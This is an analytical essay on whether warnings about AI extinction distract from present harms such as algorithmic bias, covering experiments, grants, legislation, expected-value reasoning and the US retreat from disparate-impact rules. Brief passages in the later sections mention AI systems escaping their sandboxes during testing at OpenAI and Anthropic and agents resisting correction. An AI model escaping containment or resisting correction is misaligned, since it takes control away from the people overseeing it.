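A public quarrel began in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, published its letter asking for a six-month pause. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues, who had co-written a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already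 under way, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produce.

In May 2023, AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to Goudarzi (2023), Bender responded the same day by saying that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. The following month, *Nature* published an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

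In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that warnings of extinction make such good headlines that people give them too much weight, at the expense of AI's possible benefits, other threats to humanity such as nuclear war, and harms to people who are already disadvantaged. They add that longtermism can justify this shift, since the philosopher William MacAskill concedes that it would direct resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. Jecker and colleagues still want people to take extinction seriously, but alongside other dangers. They base their case on how vivid the warnings are and who benefits from them, not on counts of articles, grants or laws.

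The argument returned after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Lennard noted that company heads were warning of extinction just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic wrote that nobody needs to wait for a possible catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing. Marcus said the constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse.

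### What would count as distraction

Blake Richards and his colleagues explained that extinction warnings could distract from other problems because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it. This is true, but it doesn't settle which subjects would get less attention. They might be outside AI, as in a question Jecker and colleagues quote from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" Alternatively, alarm about extinction might make people more curious about everything else AI does.

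Rising interest in present harms doesn't disprove distraction either, because interest might have risen more without the extinction warnings. Suppose newspapers ran 100 stories about biased algorithms last year and 150 this year, after a scare about extinction. If they would have run 200 without the scare, it displaced 50 stories. If they would have run only 120, it added 30. A good test therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

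The answer may also differ between individuals and institutions. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings, and a foundation has limited money for grants.

### The four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues look for evidence that extinction talk affects investment, executives' influence, companies' public statements and legislation, as the argument requires. They find a gap each time:

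- Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.
- Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives also had great influence, and they usually played risks down. Executives' power therefore probably comes from their existing resources.
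- Companies do not talk only about the future. Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that present harms also worry companies.
- Politicians have not neglected present harms in favour of hypothetical systems. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

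Swoboda and colleagues add that even if all four effects were real, they would not necessarily distract people from present harms, because attention to one danger can increase attention to another. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want to clean the training data, but someone worried about superintelligence may think this would achieve little.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, which is weaker than saying it is false. Distraction could happen in ways outside the four effects they consider, for example if young researchers chose to study superintelligence instead of discrimination. A few examples of laws and company decisions also can't establish how often politicians or companies neglect present harms. Readers have a particular reason to check how the team chose its examples, because one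 member, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

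Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group saw five about present harms such as bias, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

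Participants then rated several outcomes on three measures. Capability meant how likely AI was to cause the problem or be able to cause it. Likelihood meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and impact meant how significant it would be if it happened. These are the main effects of the extinction headlines:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
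|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
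| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably have met that threshold by luck alone. They adjusted the p-values to allow for this.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. In the control group too, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

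One result does suggest that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment did not reproduce the drop, and its published figures suggest that a real drop of more than about 0.2 points there is unlikely. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points, so a small effect on this measure is possible, but the experiments give little support for a large one.

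Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. That is a fair summary for people who have just read a few headlines, but it may not hold after months of news. The main measures also let participants raise one rating without lowering another, whereas an editor with one front-page space has to choose between stories. If a story about extinction replaces one about a wrongful arrest, readers may never hear about the arrest.

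The experiments provide even less evidence about governments and foundations. A senator could still worry about discrimination but spend the whole year on a bill about superintelligence because party leaders, lobbyists and reporters wanted one.

### Policy, searches and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's 2023 evidence about institutions. Grunewald, an AI governance researcher whose work is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, compared interest in present harms before and after that spring's extinction warnings.

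President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The UK's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said other national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

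Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings. Grunewald also used a simple statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. In the model, extinction searches were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, but with fewer for copyright and slightly fewer for AI ethics. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Grunewald called this evidence weak.

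Critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as quickly after the extinction warnings as before. Bender, Narayanan and Whittaker each had a sudden jump in followers around the time of the warnings or soon after. Arguing that the warnings were a distraction may have helped these critics, because reporters covering the warnings wanted to hear from someone who disagreed.

Grants to groups working on present harms also rose. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

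These figures make a sudden collapse of interest in 2023 very unlikely. But they are now three years old, and foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have come before the warnings. The policy evidence is the most outdated. According to Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election, calling them barriers to innovation. People did lose federal protections against present harms, but the administration did not give fear of extinction as the reason.

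### News and laws since then

Extinction takes up little of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to classify press coverage from around the world, and only about 3.5% of the risks identified were existential. If newspapers had given that space to the other risks in proportion to their existing coverage, coverage of each would have grown by less than 4%. However, the study counted mentions without measuring their prominence, and its data predate the warnings of September 2026.

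An average can also hide differences between audiences, because a reader who follows only one outlet may hear about only one kind of danger. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) describes left-leaning American outlets covering biased mortgage software and wrongful arrests, and some right-leaning outlets covering systems that might destroy humanity.

Critics who say extinction warnings draw attention from present harms have some support from international policy. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) identifies a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. It attributes the gap partly to private interests and rivalry between countries, so the gap does not prove that fear of extinction caused the neglect of documented harms.

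The evidence from Washington is mixed. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals and enacted measures. Each document could cover several risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
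| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |

Dangerous capabilities, which include helping people make weapons, get more mentions than discrimination. But loss of control, the danger at the centre of the dispute, gets fewer than half as many. Lennard's complaint about data centres has better support, because hardly any documents cover environmental harm in detail. A language model classified the documents, and MIT cautions that it tended to overstate their coverage. The totals also combine six years, so we can't tell from them whether one subject gained attention at another's expense.

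State legislatures have given more attention to present harms than to catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classifies 11.7% of that year's state AI bills as dealing with automated or high-risk decisions and 9.6% with employment, compared with 5.4% for AI safety and 2.9% for frontier (most advanced) models.

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports, however, that broad protection against algorithmic discrimination almost collapsed in 2026. Colorado greatly narrowed its 2024 law on the subject. Extinction warnings could have drawn attention from the issue, but laws on frontier models advanced slowly too. By July, Illinois was the only state whose legislature had passed a full frontier safety bill that year. States had meanwhile enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six restricting health insurers'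 use of AI, all of which address present harms.

Federal pressure is a more likely cause. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a new task force to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centres, and state legislators became more active on both.

Connecticut looks most like a case of one worry replacing another. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes how the state's legislature passed over a broad AI bill for a narrower law on frontier developers, chatbots and young people's safety. But the broad approach had already failed twice, and Babwah Brennen reports that the frontier part of the new law only protects whistleblowers. New York's Senate, by contrast, passed a bill against algorithmic discrimination that would require independent audits.

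A draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationwide and block some state laws on AI development for three years, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The draft suggests that frontier models are prominent on the federal agenda, though it would leave many other state laws in place. But the warnings have not produced strict laws on frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the toughest state bills on these models failed, while milder ones that copied existing industry practice passed.

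Enthusiasm for AI may distract politicians from present harms more than fear of extinction does. Migineishvili and colleagues read the reports of AI committees in 18 states and found that the committees consistently emphasised benefits over risks of every kind.

### Whether the two worries share causes

Brauner and Chan, who helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argue in the *TIME* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that worries about extinction and present harms need not compete. They trace both problems to the same causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. Another is competition without enough accountability, which leads organisations to use systems before checking them properly.

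They propose four measures against both kinds of harm:

- The public should have more control over computing power and data, including monitoring of very large computing projects.
- Independent auditors should examine AI companies and their systems.
- People should oversee critical decisions, and nobody should use AI for the most dangerous purposes, such as lethal autonomous weapons.
- Companies should spend less on making AI smarter and more on safety, transparency and social effects, with more public money for researchers outside industry.

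Audits and oversight could plausibly help with both, but the listed measures overlap less in practice than they appear to. Monitoring large computing projects would not have caught COMPAS or the Dutch benefits model, neither of which needed much computing power. An auditor who checks whether a model can help make a pathogen needs different skills from one who checks whether a model rejects older applicants. Brauner and Chan accept that the work sometimes differs. Where it does, the two kinds can compete for staff and money.

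*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that the damage AI does to politics and society now could make existential disasters more likely. If so, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to reduce present harms. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate the size of the effect.

### Records that could settle the question

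It is unclear what governments and funders would have done without the warnings. Public evidence is most limited on research funding. Grunewald's grants went to a handful of organisations, and a rise in their funding doesn't show what happened elsewhere. A better study would follow the same foundations for several years and record how much each gave to work on extinction, on present AI harms and on everything else. If a foundation's grants for extinction work grew while its grants for present harms shrank, its internal records might show whether one replaced the other. Studying companies in the same way would require them to publish similar figures for their own research teams.

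Researchers studying legislatures could count hearing days, staff and amendments as well as bills, because a bill may sit untouched for years. They would also need to account for lobbying, elections and federal pressure, which can change the agenda at the same time as an extinction scare.

Researchers could use the warnings of September 2026 to test Lennard's point about timing, because Coxon's thread appeared suddenly and probably received much more attention in some places than in others. They could compare local news, council meetings and bills on data centres or classroom AI before and after 8 September. If the warnings distracted people, activity on those subjects should have fallen furthest below its earlier trend where extinction received the most coverage. If activity held steady or rose in those places, the argument would be much weaker for local politics, though foundations and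 national governments might still have shifted their priorities.

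## Deciding what to act on when both worries are uncertain

Even if talk of extinction doesn't distract people from present harms, a foundation with $10 million has to choose what to fund, and a legislature has to choose which bill to debate first. Neither can wait until someone has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe or counted the biased systems in use.

### A small chance of a very large loss

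The usual argument for acting on an unlikely catastrophe is based on multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That amounts to eight million expected deaths, the average if many worlds faced the same odds. A programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would save 80,000 expected lives. If it cost $1 billion, that would be $12,500 a life, while US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they set safety rules. By this reasoning, the programme is worth funding even for someone who is 99.9% sure that AI will not kill everyone.

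One objection is that the 0.1% is made up. College graduates' median estimate of the risk was 5% or about one in 15 million, depending on how researchers asked. The programme would save an expected four million lives at the first figure and about five lives at the second. There is even less evidence for the "one hundredth". A safety programme can also backfire, as Marcus thinks the early warnings did by helping to start today's AI companies. If the programme had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected saving would drop from 80,000 lives to 16,000.

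Even if an estimate of extinction risk is made up, replacing it with zero would need evidence too. It makes more sense to ask how small the risk would have to be before a programme to reduce it stopped being worth the money. At $10 million a life, a $1 billion programme has to save 100 expected lives. With a world population of 8 billion, a programme that removed 1% of the risk would do that if the chance of extinction were above about one in 800,000. A critic can then argue that the risk is lower than that, or that the programme would remove less of it.

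A second objection is that this reasoning can justify anything. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even the faintest chance of it outweighs everything else. The simple calculation avoids this objection because eight billion deaths is finite. At odds of one in ten billion, it gives less than one expected death. The objection is much stronger against versions that count future people. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance gives 10,000 expected deaths, and nobody can tell a chance that small from one a thousand times smaller.

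Richards and colleagues also point out that humanity spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because other problems are more pressing. Still, NASA tracks large asteroids, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to change its orbit. Astronomers can estimate the danger from craters and orbits, and nobody can do the same for AI, but the example still supports modest spending on a remote danger. Richards and colleagues accept some research on extinction from AI and object only to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

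The third objection is that present harms have known remedies. A funder who pays to correct another hospital algorithm has a good idea of what to expect, since the first correction reduced Black patients' excess of chronic illness by 84%. Present harms also have identifiable victims, such as Tammy Dobbs, whose home care Arkansas cut. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace part of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety to a difference in values. Safety research mostly tries to protect the greatest number of people, while ethics research gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

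Expected value cannot settle that difference. Dobbs had a complaint against a particular government, which could not have answered it by saying that it had saved more lives by spending her care money elsewhere. But a rule that always put identifiable victims first would leave nothing for vaccines or flood defences, whose beneficiaries nobody can name. A funder can avoid part of the problem by comparing what the next $10 million would do for each cause, rather than asking which cause matters more overall. The first grants in a neglected field often achieve more than later ones, which is a reason to divide the money.

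### Which mistake would be worse

Someone assessing existential dangers can miss a real one or believe in an imaginary one. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend guarding against both errors with a risk matrix, a grid that companies use to sort dangers by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. The grid is a useful reminder that a danger can deserve attention because of either its likelihood or its impact. But "low likelihood" could cover both a 1% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance, and the expected deaths from these differ by a factor of 10,000.

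It helps to ask as well who would pay for each mistake and whether anyone could undo it.

| Mistake | Possible cost | Who would mainly bear it | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing too much about catastrophe | Costly rules, delayed benefits, power in a few approved hands | Patients, small developers, the public | Partly, since powerful companies and agencies resist losing power |
| Doing too little about catastrophe | Mass death, or permanent loss of control | Everyone, including people with no say in AI | Not after extinction |
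| Doing too much about bias | Abandoning tools that beat human judgement, or favouring people by group | People the tool would have helped, and applicants passed over | Usually |
| Doing too little about bias | Years of wrongful refusals that nobody notices | Groups the system misjudges | For future decisions, but not for lost jobs, health or liberty |

Too much caution can also kill people. Suppose AI-designed medicines would save a million people a year, and a strict safety rule delayed them for two years, so that two million people died. If the risk of extinction is 0.1%, the rule has to remove a quarter of that risk to save as many people as the delay kills, but if the risk is 1%, it has to remove only a fortieth. The rule could therefore save far more people than it kills, or far fewer, depending on the risk of extinction, which nobody knows.

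Caution about bias can also do harm. If New York City rejected every bail algorithm because some are biased, it would give up any chance of the large drop in jailing projected in the 2018 simulation. That would hurt the people who stayed in jail, many of whom would be Black.

The people who make these decisions seldom suffer the worst effects of their mistakes. An AI company profits from a fast release, while everyone shares the danger. An employer saves money on recruiters by using software to screen applicants, and those it wrongly rejects never learn what happened. This is a reason to give outsiders a say in both kinds of decision.

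Extinction is irreversible, so people have good reason to act against it earlier and on weaker evidence than they would for most other dangers. Waiting can still be sensible if people decide in advance what would make them stop waiting. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommended dealing with urgent harms first, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Fifteen months later, in the TasteVal study, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The Brookings article may still be right about priorities, but its claim that there was plenty of time needs new support.

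### Dropping the rules on unintended discrimination

The US federal government has acted on the view that the worry about algorithmic bias is overstated. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intends it. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that an employer is not liable if business necessity justifies the practice.

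Suppose a program that screens job applicants passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. The pass rate for Black applicants is two-thirds of the rate for white applicants. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. An employer that shows the screening is related to the job may still lose in court if it refused to use an equally good method that would have excluded fewer Black applicants.

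This approach suits algorithmic bias because much of it is unintended. A ban on intentional discrimination would cover the age limits that iTutorGroup's software allegedly applied, but probably not a program like the hospital algorithm, which did not use race.

The agencies have carried out the order one after another:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lending, removed disparate impact from its rules on equal credit from 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it had already stopped using the idea in supervision and enforcement.
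- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports.
- The Education Department followed in July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, notes that officials had most notably applied the standard to school discipline, because schools suspend and expel Black students more often.
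- The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement on 7 August, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

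The government's main reason is that the old rules themselves cause discrimination. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that they violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment by requiring organisations to rebalance results by race. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025) quotes the order as saying that the threat of liability "all but requires" businesses to "engage in racial balancing". Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also said disparate-impact cases exceed its authority. O'Neil's *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'* (2026), an opinion article supporting the change, objects that under earlier guidance a school could be accused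 of discrimination for punishing students of one race more often, even if those students broke the rules more often.

O'Neil is right that unequal results do not prove unequal treatment. Defenders of COMPAS made the same point about false positive rates. But a gap in results only starts a legal inquiry, and an employer that can justify its test wins. The worry about racial balancing is more serious, because an employer that doubts its test is valid may find it easier to adjust the results than to defend them in court. The hospital case had a better outcome, because correcting what the software predicted made it better at finding sick people of any race.

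Critics also dispute the government's reading of the law. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding, and objects that it pushes agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift settlements already won. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its credit rule, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

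### Who can still sue

A president can tell agencies what to enforce but cannot repeal a statute. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces disparate-impact liability to a 1971 Supreme Court ruling and notes that Congress amended the main job discrimination law in 1991. That amendment wrote disparate impact into the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. Borrowers are in a weaker position because, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB that the credit law does not cover disparate impact.

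The retreat matters most where only an agency could enforce the rules. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private people cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations that the Education and Transportation Departments have now cut back. They also cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act. A parent who thinks a school's software unfairly singles out Black pupils for discipline would therefore have to prove intentional discrimination or rely on state law.

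State law is also under pressure. The 2025 order on disparate impact asked the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state rules on the subject, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then greatly narrowed it. Trump had singled it out in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects.

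The best-known private case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued in 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through it without success. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead, so the case depends on the legal theory that the agencies are abandoning. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether its software does.

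Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" deals with a different complaint. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. The order covers government purchases, not software chosen by private employers or hospitals. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts.

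The government's claim here is that efforts to prevent one bias in AI have created another. The 2025 studies in which chatbots favoured women's names and Black applicants give that claim some support. Critics reply that there is no agreed test of neutrality, so companies may train their models to please whoever is in office. The order strengthens this objection by treating "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as ideological concepts. A developer who corrects a model's bias towards white applicants could reasonably wonder whether a government buyer would approve.

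It is too early to measure what the retreat has done to job applicants or borrowers, and the retreat itself could make its effects harder to see. If companies expect no federal case over unintended bias, they have less reason to compare their results by group, and without those comparisons few people will know that a problem exists. A fall in reported cases would then be poor evidence that the software had become fairer.

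### Measures that might serve both worries

Some measures could reduce both dangers, so governments could adopt them without first settling how likely each danger is. Bristow and colleagues find that people in AI ethics and AI safety already support many of the same proposals. But proposals with the same name can involve different tasks.

Outside testers could check a hiring program for bias and a language model for its ability to help make a weapon. To check for bias, they need records of many applicants, broken down by group, and the public benefits from seeing the results. Testing the language model requires early access to it, and publishing the details could teach somebody how to make the weapon. A law that simply requires "independent testing" lets companies choose the easier kind.

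Incident reports work well when an AI system escapes its sandbox, because engineers can learn a great deal from a single near miss. Bias rarely produces a visible incident. An applicant rejected by a screening program does not know how it treated everyone else, so regulators need figures on all its decisions as well as reports of unusual ones.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm when victims can prove their case and the company can pay. Sætra and Danaher also discuss insurance, which spreads a loss among many people. Liability and insurance can work for a wrongful arrest or a data breach, but not for a disaster that ruins the company and its insurer. Victims of bias face a different obstacle if the law makes them prove that somebody intended it.

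The two worries differ most in how well limits on deployment address them. A city can prevent a biased welfare model from doing harm by never using it. But the summer's escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, before any customer was involved. If loss of control can begin inside the laboratory, a rule that applies only on release comes too late, and governments would need to limit training or what companies may do with unreleased models.

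Some measures against one danger could make the other worse. Richards and colleagues accept that stopping companies from publishing their models and training data would make sense if the aim were to prevent an AI that humans can't control. But it could also make AI systems less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Outside researchers often look for bias in models that anyone can download, so they would lose some of their best material.

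A government that is unsure about both dangers can start with measures that address both. Whistleblower protection is a good candidate, since an employee might reveal a hidden bias audit or an AI system's hidden escape. Better security and clear records of who approved a system should also help with both. These steps are much less burdensome than a ban, and a later government could reverse them. They would not be enough if Hubinger's estimate were right, so a government that chooses only measures everyone accepts is betting that the danger is smaller.

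### Catastrophe from the build-up of smaller harms

The two worries would have more in common if present harms could add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

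Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. False videos have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has left many people without work. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries too divided to cooperate drift into war. No system in the story has to be superintelligent or aim to harm humanity.

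One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives the coronavirus pandemic as an example of a local crisis that spread everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim about spread, but it doesn't show that a connected world would be unable to rebuild, since most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh offers no probability for the accumulative route, and says researchers still need ways to model it and to recognise when disruptions are approaching a dangerous level.

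If the accumulative route is real, it changes what governments should watch. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control similar to that of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She thinks governments could do both.

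Under the theory, people who care mainly about survival have more reason to reduce some present harms than others. Attacks on power grids and the loss of trust in elections plausibly weaken a society's defences, but a program that underrates older job applicants may do great harm without making collapse more likely. Such discrimination is still wrong, and a budget based only on the risk of collapse would neglect it.

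### How far AI ethics and AI safety can agree

Researchers have tried for years to bring the two fields together. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see their subjects as disconnected. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take both short-term and long-term risks seriously but want the debate to focus on accountability instead of superintelligence.

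AI safety research is broader than its reputation, which is part of the case for reconciling the two concerns. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) screened nearly 2,800 papers from a November 2023 search, kept 383, and sorted the risks they covered into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that make a system fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents resisting correction, and included the few papers on superintelligence. They argue that presenting safety as mainly about extinction puts off other researchers and leads people who doubt the extinction forecasts to resist safety measures in general.

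Their figures show that a great deal of ordinary safety research exists, but not what share of the field it makes up. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", but not for "fair" or "bias". "Robust" is the usual term for a program that copes with noisy data. They also left out online forum discussions and most unpublished research, where much of the writing on extinction appears, though they acknowledge that these sources are important in this field.

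Sætra and Danaher think that ordinary risk management could help the fields work together despite their disagreements. They imagine a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether its polluting business can survive. A sensible board would prepare for both. A company can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it, so admitting that extinction is possible does not commit anyone to a ban.

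The comparison understates how hard the AI dispute is, because the chemical company has one board that can decide and both executives presumably accept that the other's problem exists. AI has no such board, and some critics think even discussing extinction helps the industry. Sætra and Danaher concede that people who trace the worry about extinction to eugenics are unlikely to fill in a risk matrix with those who hold it. They see a slim chance of a truce over a few shared aims, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

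In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) argues that the central disagreement is over whether the risk of extinction is real, and that no wording can reconcile the two views. If the risk is imaginary, money spent on it could do more good elsewhere, but if it is real, trying to silence the people who study it is a serious mistake. Häggström, whose own work is mostly on the safety side, adds that in his experience safety researchers seldom object to work on bias, while many ethics researchers want talk of extinction to stop.

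He finds ethics researchers' arguments weak or missing, so he suggests that they dismiss the risk for psychological reasons. This is the least convincing part of his essay. Others could explain his own view the same way, and we can't judge whether the risk is real from a critic's psychology any more than from an executive's shares. Thorstad and Marcus have also made arguments against parts of the extinction case that deserve an answer, even if other sceptics have not.

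In public debate, Häggström no longer likes to invoke people who might live millions of years from now, because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. He would like ethics and safety researchers to unite against a third camp, the accelerationists, who fear that excessive caution will delay AI's benefits. Émile Torres rejects that alliance, believing that safety researchers will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it.

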